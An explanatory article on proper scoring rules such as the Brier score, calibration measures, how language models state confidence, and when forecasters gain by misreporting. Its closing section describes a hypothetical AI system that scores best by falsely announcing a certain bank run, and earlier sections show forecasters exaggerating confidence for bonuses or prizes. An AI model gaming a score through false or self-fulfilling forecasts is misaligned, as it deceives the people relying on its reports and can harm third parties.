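# Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, and whether AI models optimise them when told the rule

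## What does it mean to score a stated probability?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the later outcome into a number. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasters. AI researchers use them to measure how well the confidence of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, matches their record, and sometimes to train the models. The best-known rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Statisticians call it a proper rule, which roughly means that a forecaster who wants a good score can do no better than state what it believes. Because a language model can be told which rule applies, researchers can ask whether it then adjusts its answers to suit that rule.

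Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* explains that an American forecast of this sort refers to at least a hundredth of an inch of rain at a particular point over a stated period, typically 12 hours. That much rain either falls or doesn't, but one outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability. If it rains, the forecaster looks good, but so do colleagues who said 55% or 100%. If it stays dry, the forecaster can fairly reply that a 70% chance allowed for that. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

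A scoring rule avoids this problem by measuring how far the forecast was from what happened. Let $q$ be the stated probability of rain and $y$ the outcome, with $y = 1$ if it rained and $y = 0$ if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared difference, $(q - y)^2$, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if it rains and $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$ if it stays dry. Because the difference is squared, doubling the error quadruples the score. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the weather, while a forecast that is completely certain and wrong scores 1.

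Here is an invented working week:

| Day | Stated chance of rain, $q$ | Outcome, $y$ | $(q-y)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.7 | 1 (rain) | 0.09 |
| Tuesday | 0.9 | 1 (rain) | 0.01 |
| Wednesday | 0.2 | 0 (dry) | 0.04 |
| Thursday | 0.6 | 0 (dry) | 0.36 |
| Friday | 0.1 | 0 (dry) | 0.01 |

The penalties add up to 0.51, so the average over five forecasts is 0.102, which is better than the 0.25 that saying 50% every day would have given. But most of the week's penalty comes from Thursday. If it had rained that day, the average would have been 0.062, with no change in the forecaster's ability. A handful of forecasts is too few to judge anyone's ability well, and the experiments that use the Brier score average it over hundreds or thousands of questions.

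### What Brier was worried about

When Brier wrote, meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. He complained that grading changes the forecasts. He explained that a forecaster who knows the grading system may start "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect one's score than to work out the weather.

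Suppose a weather office deducts ten points from its forecasters' scores for a missed storm and one point for a false alarm. A forecaster who gives a storm a 20% chance expects to lose 2 points by forecasting calm (20% of ten) and only 0.8 points by forecasting a storm (80% of one). So he forecasts a storm even though he thinks calm is more likely. The office may have good reason to penalise missed storms more heavily, since they do more harm than false alarms, but nobody can tell from his forecast how likely he thinks a storm is.

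Brier wanted a grading scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He thought this difficult or even impossible in general, and claimed to have found one case where it could be done, namely when the forecaster states probabilities. (Why the squared difference has this effect takes a short proof, which belongs to the next section.)

His own formula differs slightly from the one above. He allowed for any number of possible outcomes, such as cold, normal and warm, and had the forecaster give a probability to each. The score adds up the squared differences over all of the outcomes and then averages over occasions:

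$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(f_{ij} - E_{ij})^2$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, the formula counts every error twice, because a forecaster who says 70% for rain has also said 30% for no rain and misses by the same amount on both. Brier's version therefore runs from 0 to 2, while the common two-outcome version keeps only one of the two terms and runs from 0 to 1. Papers on language models mostly use the 0-to-1 version, because they score only whether the model's answer was correct.

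Brier's worked example consists of ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten days. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would have done best to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44. A forecaster who tried to look decisive by declaring rain impossible on all ten days would have been right seven times but scored 0.60, worse than the constant 30% forecast. Brier expected forecasters to learn quickly that they would deceive only themselves by giving nothing but zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

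By 1988 the Brier score was among the most widely used measures for rain probabilities, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988), and the National Weather Service was using a slightly modified version.

### Accuracy and calibration

A good Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration, which people often confuse. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. A calibrated forecaster is right on 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence.

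Two forecasters, Ruth and Carl, each predict "rain" or "no rain" for ten days and state how confident they are. Four of the days turn out wet. Ruth says "no rain" every day with 60% confidence. She is right on six of the ten days, so her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Carl looks at the sky, gives different answers on different days, and gets eight of the ten right, so he is more accurate than Ruth. But he claims 100% confidence every time, so his calibration is worse.

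When we score each forecaster's confidence against whether the answer was correct, Ruth gets a Brier score of 0.24 and Carl gets 0.20. Carl does better despite his overconfidence because his answers contain information that hers lack. If he kept the same answers but claimed 80% confidence, his score would fall to 0.16. A forecaster can therefore get a lower Brier score by knowing more, without being better calibrated.

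Researchers who want to measure calibration alone often report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Ruth's ECE is a perfect 0 and Carl's is 0.2, which reverses their order under the Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that anyone can push ECE towards zero by quoting the overall accuracy on every question, as Ruth does. Brier had noticed a similar problem. He grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and compared each group with how often it had rained, but he warned that a good match was not enough to make forecasts useful, and that one also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 100%.

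### How a language model comes to state a probability

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one. When a chatbot writes "I'm 70% sure", it generates the "70%" in the same way, so the figure is not necessarily one of those probabilities.

A model's stated confidence is the probability it writes down for its own answer being correct. The model writes this number, such as "70%", by the same process it uses for all other text. In an early example from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), the language model GPT-3 answers the question "What is 952 – 55?" with 897 and then writes a confidence of 61%. The answer is correct, so the Brier penalty is $0.39^2$, or about 0.15. Researchers usually get a stated confidence by asking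 the model for it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct.

Researchers disagree about whether the written number reflects anything inside the model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two ways the number could reflect something inside the model: it could be a readout of the token probabilities, or a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

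Some evidence supports the richer account. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes research which found that models compute a confidence while writing the answer and retrieve it later, and that this stored signal explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number is pure imitation. But stated confidence doesn't always reflect the signal. The same paper reports that some small models' stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, although a simple classifier could separate them moderately well using the models' internal activity.

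Token probabilities are also a flawed standard for judging the written number, because they depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang took the answers that five openly available models had given to questions from four datasets, and measured the token probability of each of those same answers after different lead-in text. The average was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. The lead-in also changed how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, from clearly worse than stated confidence to somewhat better. So if a model writes "70%" and its token probability is 15%, the model isn't necessarily misreporting a belief. The gap may only be due to the lead-in text used in the measurement.

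Here, the score applies to the number the model writes. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, users see the text and not the token probabilities, and the same is true of software that acts on the text.

### Trained on a rule, told a rule, or neither

A scoring rule can reach a language model by two routes, and much of the time it doesn't reach the model at all.

One route is training by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm changes a model so that its outputs earn higher numerical rewards. The usual reward for question answering is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as real knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had their model write an answer and a confidence, and subtracted the Brier penalty on the confidence from the usual reward. An answer given with 70% confidence then earns $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$ if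 it is correct and $0 - 0.49 = -0.49$ if it is wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, generalised the set-up to any pair of formulas that set the rewards for correct and wrong answers at each level of confidence. The model doesn't need to read or understand the formula, because the reward changes its internal settings over many rounds of training.

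The other route is the prompt, the text that a model receives before it replies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state their scoring openly, including the confidence above which an answer is worth giving. This gives a model the option to abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, also counts expressions of uncertainty as abstention, and classes replies that decline but then offer a guess as partial abstention.

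Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested such a rule on a set of openly available models. For a threshold of 75%, Moon added a line instructing the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and stating that an abstention will count as 75% correct. Moon also gave the models the same questions without the rule, for comparison. An experiment like this doesn't change the model's internal settings, so the added line is its only information about the rule. To follow the rule, the model would have to understand that line, estimate its own chance of being right, and compare the estimate with the threshold.

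The remaining situation is ordinary use, in which a person asks for a recipe, a diagnosis or a bug fix and doesn't mention scoring. The model may state a confidence if asked, or hedge without being asked. Its training may well have included a scoring rule even though the prompt doesn't, so results from one of these situations don't carry over to another without further argument. A model trained on the Brier score could still state sensible probabilities to people who have never heard of it, while a model that adjusts its answers to a rule in the prompt might not state sensible probabilities once the rule is removed.

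Developers publish little about how reliable their models' confidence is in everyday use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 had included some.

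## Why does the Brier score reward the honest probability?

A forecaster has to choose a number before the outcome is known, so the most it can aim for is a good score on average. Let $p$ be the chance of rain as the forecaster sees it and $q$ the chance it states. With probability $p$ it rains, and the Brier penalty is $(1-q)^2$. With probability $1-p$ it stays dry, and the penalty is $q^2$. Weighting each penalty by its probability gives the expected penalty:

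$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

Multiplying out leaves $p - 2pq + q^2$. Adding and subtracting $p^2$ then gives

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster controls only $q$, which appears only in the first term. That term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The honest probability therefore gives a lower expected penalty than any other report, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. A rule that is merely proper allows other reports to tie with the honest one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard survey of the theory, traces the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

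If the stated probability misses the forecaster's belief by $d$, the misreport costs $d^2$ on average, whether it is too high or too low. For a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%, the numbers are:

| Stated chance, $q$ | Cost of misreporting, $(q-p)^2$ | Unavoidable part, $p(1-p)$ | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
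| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In Brier's ten-day example, the same formula, doubled to match his scale, gives a score of $2 \times 0.21 = 0.42$ for a constant forecast of 30% and $2 \times (0.09 + 0.21) = 0.60$ for a constant forecast of 0%.

The unavoidable part, $p(1-p)$, is largest for an even chance, at 0.25, and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. A mediocre forecaster in a desert can therefore get a better Brier score than an excellent one in a changeable climate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations. Scores for two language models tested on different questions are therefore not directly comparable.

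### How strong the incentive is

The average penalty for misreporting is the square of the gap between the stated and true probabilities, so small misreports make little difference. If the true probability is 70%, saying 65% adds 0.0025 to the score on average, while saying 90% adds sixteen times as much. Chance easily hides a difference as small as the first. Suppose every day has a 70% chance of rain, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 65%. The average gap between their scores reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 1,300 days. If the second forecaster always says 100% instead, it takes about 40 days. Forecasters can therefore soon detect gross overconfidence from their scores, but they learn very little about the last few percentage points.

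The proof treats $p$ as the forecaster's belief, which may be wrong. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and it rains on 60% of such days, it will state 70%, and its average penalty will be 0.01 higher than if it had stated 60%. A proper rule gives the forecaster a reason to report its belief and also a reason to improve it, since a more accurate belief lowers the average penalty.

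The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about its expected score. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with people who are paid for rain forecasts and want to earn as much as possible on average. The next section covers forecasters with other aims. The proof also assumes that the chance of the event doesn't depend on the forecaster, which is true of rain but not always of a model choosing its own answers.

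### Rules that reward the wrong number

It's tempting to skip the squaring and charge the plain distance between forecast and outcome, $|q-y|$. The expected penalty is then

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q(1-2p)$$

which is a straight line in $q$. If $p$ is above one half, the line slopes downwards and the best report is 100%. If $p$ is below one half, the best report is 0%. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the linear score, which pays a forecaster the probability it gave to whatever happened, and find it improper "despite its intuitive appeal". For a yes-or-no event, this is just one minus the absolute error.

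The squared penalty avoids this because the effect of changing the report $q$ depends on its current value. A small increase in $q$ lowers the penalty for rain at a rate of $2(1-q)$ and raises the penalty for a dry day at a rate of $2q$. At a report of 70%, those rates are 0.6 and 1.4. For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%, the expected decrease is $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ and the expected increase is $0.3 \times 1.4 = 0.42$, so there is no reason to move the report in either direction. Under absolute error both rates are always 1, so the same forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting 100%.

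A steeper penalty doesn't reward honesty either. If the rule cubes the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 90% minimises their expected penalty by saying 75%, because the lower forecast reduces the large penalty they would face if the event didn't happen by more than enough to offset the added penalty if it did.

Rescaling a proper rule can make it improper. Weather services often report a skill score, which divides the forecaster's Brier score by that of a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain, and subtracts the result from one. Suppose the reference forecast is 30% and the service computes the skill score for a single day. The reference forecast's penalty is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes errors on dry days count more than five times as much as errors on rainy days. A forecaster who believes the chance of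 rain is 70% then gets the best expected skill score by saying 30%. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores of this kind are generally improper, but that for the Brier version the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, as Murphy showed in 1973.

Expected calibration error (ECE) has a different fault, which is that it can rank honest confidences below a single figure repeated on every question. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of the ten easy ones and a 50% chance on each of the ten hard ones, and reports those probabilities as its confidences. It gets all ten easy questions right and four of the hard ones. Each bin shows a gap of 0.1, so its ECE is 0.1. If it had reported 70% on every question, its ECE would have been zero, since it got 14 of 20 right. The Brier score favours the honest confidences, which score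 0.13, over the constant 70%, which scores 0.21 (lower is better).

Mucsányi and colleagues warn that someone could use this trick to win a competition. They still find ECE useful as an indicator because it runs from 0 to 1 and measures distance from perfect calibration, which makes it easy to read. But ECE depends on the number of bins, so the same answers can get one ECE with ten bins and another with twenty.

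### Splitting the score into three parts

The Brier score punishes the constant 70% because it contains more than calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate its ingredients. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts in group $k$, $q_k$ the probability stated there, $\bar{y}_k$ the share of them on which the event happened, and $\bar{y}$ the share over all $N$ forecasts. Then

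$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones, and the formula subtracts it because better separation lowers the penalty. Uncertainty is the penalty a forecaster would get for stating the overall frequency every time.

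Take 20 invented forecasts:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Share of rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

It rained on 8 of the 20 days, or 40%. The stated chance is off by 0.1 in both groups, so reliability is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Each group's rain frequency differs from the overall 0.4 by 0.3, so resolution is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Uncertainty is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. The Brier score is therefore $0.01 - 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16$. Scoring the days one by one gives total penalties of 3.2, and $3.2/20$ is also 0.16.

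If this forecaster had said 70% and 10% instead of 80% and 20%, its reliability term would have fallen to zero and its score to 0.15. To lower the score further, it would have to distinguish wet days from dry ones better. A forecaster that says 40% every day also has perfect reliability, but it has zero resolution and scores 0.24. ECE is similar to the reliability term but uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. It has no resolution term, so a constant forecast can score well on it without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

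The three parts add up exactly only if every forecast in a group states the same probability. If a group includes forecasts of both 71% and 78%, small leftover terms appear.

We can split the scores of Ruth and Carl, the two forecasters from the previous section, into reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms. Ruth was right on 60% of her answers and always claimed 60%, so her reliability and resolution terms are zero and her uncertainty term is 0.24. Carl was right on 80% and always claimed 100%, so his reliability term is 0.04, his resolution term is zero and his uncertainty term is 0.16, for a total of 0.20. His whole advantage comes from the uncertainty term. In a rain forecast, that term depends only on the weather. But Ruth and Carl gave confidences in their own answers, so here it depends on how often those answers were right, and a forecaster can change that by answering differently.

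### The logarithmic and spherical scores

The Brier score is one of many strictly proper rules. The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of $-\ln$ of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. The spherical score is instead a reward, equal to that probability divided by $\sqrt{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$. The table below shows the penalty under each rule when a forecaster gave an event the stated probability and the event did not happen. For the spherical score, the penalty is 1 minus the reward, so that it can be compared with the other two.

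| Stated chance of an event that did not happen | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The columns use different scales, so the useful comparison is how each one grows. Raising a wrong forecast from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty by about a fifth and doubles the logarithmic one. A single wrong forecast made with complete certainty makes a forecaster's average logarithmic score infinite, however good the later forecasts are. Under the Brier and spherical rules, the largest possible penalty is 1.

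The rules also differ in how they penalise errors in opposite directions. If a forecaster believes 70%, saying either 50% or 90% instead adds 0.04 to the average Brier penalty. Under the logarithmic score, saying 50% adds 0.08 and saying 90% adds 0.15. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1971 proof by the statistician Leonard Savage that if a proper rule for a yes-or-no event adds the same penalty for saying $q$ when you believe $p$ as for saying $p$ when you believe $q$, that added penalty must be proportional to $(p-q)^2$, as it is under the Brier score.

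But the Brier score treats all gaps of the same size alike, which is a weakness when the event is rare. Suppose an engineer believes that a part has a 1% chance of failing and reports 0.1%. Her report is a tenth of what she believes, yet it adds only 0.00008 to her expected Brier penalty, less than 1% of the penalty she would expect for an honest report. Under the logarithmic score, the misreport adds about 25%. Someone who cares about the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk will therefore learn little from Brier scores.

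All these rules share the same best report, but they aren't equally useful for training. Mucsányi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with two objectives based on the logarithmic score. One used the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, and the other used its confidence that its top guess was right. The first objective led to about 67% accuracy and the second to 54% on average, even after the researchers had tuned the second objective's settings. A proper rule determines the best report, but training may still fail to reach it. A model can also memorise its training examples and then be confidently wrong on new ones, because the proof covers the average over all cases, not a limited sample.

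### The Brier score as a collection of bets

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave the squared difference a practical meaning by connecting proper rules to decisions that someone might make with the forecast. Without that connection, the square can look like an arbitrary choice made for mathematical convenience.

A ticket pays \$1 if it rains, and its price is $t$, between 0 and 1. A person who trusts the forecast buys the ticket if the stated chance of rain, $q$, is above $t$ and declines it otherwise. She loses $t$ if she buys and it stays dry, and she misses a profit of $1-t$ if she declines and it rains. Buying is the better choice exactly when the real chance of rain, $p$, is above $t$, because the expected loss from buying, $(1-p)t$, is then smaller than the expected profit missed by declining, $p(1-t)$.

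Now offer her tickets at every price from 0 to 1 and add up the losses. If it stays dry, she regrets each ticket she bought, which means all those priced below $q$:

$$2\int_0^q t\,dt = q^2$$

If it rains, she regrets each ticket she declined, which means all those priced above $q$:

$$2\int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-q)^2$$

The Brier score is twice the average loss from simple bets at all possible thresholds, with every threshold weighted equally.

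The bets also explain why small misreports are penalised so little. Suppose the real chance is 70% and the forecaster says 90%. She still rightly buys the tickets priced below 70 cents and declines those above 90 cents, but she mistakenly buys those in between. Her expected loss on each of these is its price minus 70 cents, which averages 10 cents. Multiplying the price range by this average gives $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, and doubling that gives the 0.04 increase in her expected Brier score. If she says 75% instead, she mistakenly buys fewer tickets and loses less on the average one, and both effects reduce the penalty.

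Under some technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a collection of such bets, with its own weight on each price. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. If a forecaster who believes $t$ does best by saying $t$, then a tiny change in its report can't lower its expected penalty. So $t$ times the amount by which the change lowers the penalty if the event happens must equal $1-t$ times the amount by which it raises the penalty if the event doesn't happen. A single weight at each $t$ therefore determines both penalties.

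A rule is strictly proper when every range of prices, however narrow, carries some weight. If a range has no weight, the forecaster can change its report within that range without affecting its score. The zero-one score, which depends only on whether the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happened, puts all its weight on a price of 50 cents. It is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% scores the same whether it reports 51% or 99%. Moon's instruction to abstain below 75% confidence likewise tests one threshold, so the answers of a model that follows it reveal only whether its confidence is below 75%.

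The weights also explain the differences between the rules. The logarithmic score gives a price of $t$ the weight $1/(t(1-t))$, which is 4 for a 50-cent ticket and about 101 for a 1-cent or 99-cent ticket, and grows without limit towards the ends. This makes it the natural choice when people will use the forecast to make decisions about extreme risks. The spherical score gives even bets almost three times the weight of extreme ones. The Brier score suits a forecaster whose audience might act at any threshold. If everyone who uses the forecast acts at the same threshold, the Brier score puts most of its weight on bets that none of them will make.

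### What all proper rules have in common

Any proper rule can also be pictured as a curve, with the forecaster's belief $p$ on the horizontal axis and an honest forecaster's expected reward on the vertical axis. Scores here are rewards, as in Gneiting and Raftery, so higher is better. For the Brier score, the curve is $-p(1-p)$, which falls from zero at $p=0$ to $-0.25$ at $p=0.5$ and rises back to zero at $p=1$. A curve shaped like this, like a hanging chain, is called convex.

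Suppose the forecaster states a fixed number, such as 90%, whatever it believes. Its reward is $-0.01$ if the event happens and $-0.81$ if it doesn't, so its expected reward is a straight line from $-0.81$ at $p = 0$ to $-0.01$ at $p = 1$. The line touches the curve at $p = 0.9$, where saying 90% is honest, and lies below it everywhere else. At $p = 0.7$ the line is at $-0.25$ and the curve is at $-0.21$, so the misreport lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Each possible report has its own line of this kind.

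According to the characterisation theorem, under mild conditions a rule is proper exactly when the honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex curve and each report gives a line that touches the curve at that report without crossing it. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. A new proper rule can therefore be made by drawing a convex curve and reading the rewards off its tangents. The curve needn't be symmetrical, so a proper rule can treat overestimates and underestimates differently.

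Convexity also means that more information never raises an honest forecaster's expected penalty. Suppose it forecasts a 70% chance of rain for a set of days, half of which have a 90% chance and half a 50% chance. If it learns to tell the two kinds of day apart, its expected Brier penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, Hendrickson and Buehler extended his result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the theorem in the 2007 journal version of their survey. Savage's 1971 paper used scoring rules to define personal probability, by asking which payments would lead a person to reveal their opinion. Sono (2006) reports in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* that Savage's paper grew out of at least ten years of discussion with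 the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti and appeared in December 1971, a month after Savage's sudden death.

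## When does a forecaster who knows the rule gain by misreporting?

The proof that a forecaster does best under the Brier score by reporting honestly assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score and cannot influence the event. Most forecasters have other concerns, such as pleasing an employer who likes confident answers or beating a rival. If we account for such a concern, we can usually calculate which report serves the forecaster best, and it is rarely the honest one.

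### When the forecaster has a side stake

Imagine a forecaster whose employer sells umbrellas and pays her a bonus that rises with the chance of rain she announces. Let $b$ be the bonus for announcing 100%, in the same units as the Brier penalty, so that announcing $q$ earns her $bq$. If she believes that the chance is $p$, her expected total is

$$bq - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

As she raises $q$, the bonus grows at the constant rate $b$. The cost of misreporting grows slowly at first and then faster, at a rate of $2(q-p)$. She does best where the two rates are equal, which is at

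$$q = p + \frac{b}{2}$$

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. With a belief of 60% and a bonus of 0.2, her best report is 70%. It earns her an extra 0.02 in bonus and costs her 0.01 in expected penalty.

However small the bonus is, the forecaster gains by exaggerating a little, because a small exaggeration barely worsens her expected Brier score. Giving the score more weight reduces the exaggeration but doesn't end it. If the Brier penalty counted double and the bonus stayed the same, her best report would be 65%. A reader who knows about the bonus can correct for it by subtracting $b/2$ from her report, except when she says 100%, which could mean any belief from 90% upwards. A reader who doesn't know about the bonus can only notice, after many forecasts, that it rains less often than she says.

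The bonus can be something other than money. A consultant whose clients come back more often when she sounds sure has the same reason to exaggerate her confidence in her advice.

### When only the best score wins

Few organisations pay forecasters according to their scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most organisations instead rank forecasters and reward those at the top. For example, the Good Judgment Project, a tournament for forecasting world events, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference.

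Suppose two forecasters both believe that the chance of rain is 70%, and the one with the lower Brier penalty wins a prize. If both say 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one of them says 71%, she is closer to the outcome whenever it rains, so she wins 70% of the time. Her expected penalty rises by only 0.0001, and she has no reason to care about that because the prize depends only on whose penalty is lower.

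Her rival can reply with 72%, and for the same reason both keep raising their forecasts until they reach 100%. A forecaster who then lowered her forecast would win only if it stayed dry, which happens 30% of the time, while staying at 100% would keep the tie and give her a 50% chance of winning.

Adding questions doesn't solve the problem if she can guess her rival's forecasts. She can copy the rival on 99 questions and say 71% on the hundredth, where both believe the probability is 70%. Their scores then differ only on that question, and she wins the contest 70% of the time.

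The forecasters don't need to share a belief for this to happen. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes 80% and the other 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event does happen, which raises her chance of winning to 80%. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who want to beat someone else as well as get a good score should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%.

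In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won an annual contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, to predict American college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled each team's chance of winning and also what the other competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, where the prizes were. That entry could differ from his best estimate of each game.

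Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed method of picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best policy. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results and a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some misreport will always do as well as the truth. Their remedy is to pick the winner by lottery. With $n$ forecasters, each starts with a chance of $1/n$, which then moves up or down according to how well she scored against the others:

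$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{own score} - \text{average score of the others}\right)$$

The score here is one minus the Brier penalty. A forecaster can't affect her rivals' scores, so she can raise her chance of the prize only by raising her own expected score, which is highest when she reports her true belief. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if both are honest. If she says 91%, her chance falls to about 49.9%.

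The lottery is fair to honest forecasters but poor at finding the best one, who may have only a slightly better chance of winning than anyone else. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the method works only if the questions are unrelated, so that a forecaster can't learn anything about one question from another.

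### When the forecast changes the event

Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the event it is about. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money, which may make the bank fail. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no such effect, as is true of rain forecasts, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

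Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the stated chance is $q$, the chance of a run becomes

$$f(q) = q - 1.5\,(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9)$$

In this setting, an honest forecast is one that is still right after people have read it. The formula allows three of them, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting some possible forecasts into the Brier score gives:

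| Stated chance of a run | Chance once readers have seen it | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The newspaper's system gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is false, since the chance is only 94.6%, and it greatly harms the bank, but it scores well because it makes the outcome easier to predict. A rain forecaster can't reduce the unavoidable part of the penalty, $p(1-p)$, but the newspaper's system can, by frightening the bank's customers.

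Weaker influence has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose that each percentage point added to the forecast adds $s$ points to the chance of the event. Minimising the expected penalty then gives

$$q - f(q) = s\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

unless the best report is 0 or 100%. If $s$ is 0.2 and the only honest forecast is 60%, the best report is about 63%, and the chance of the event becomes about 61%.

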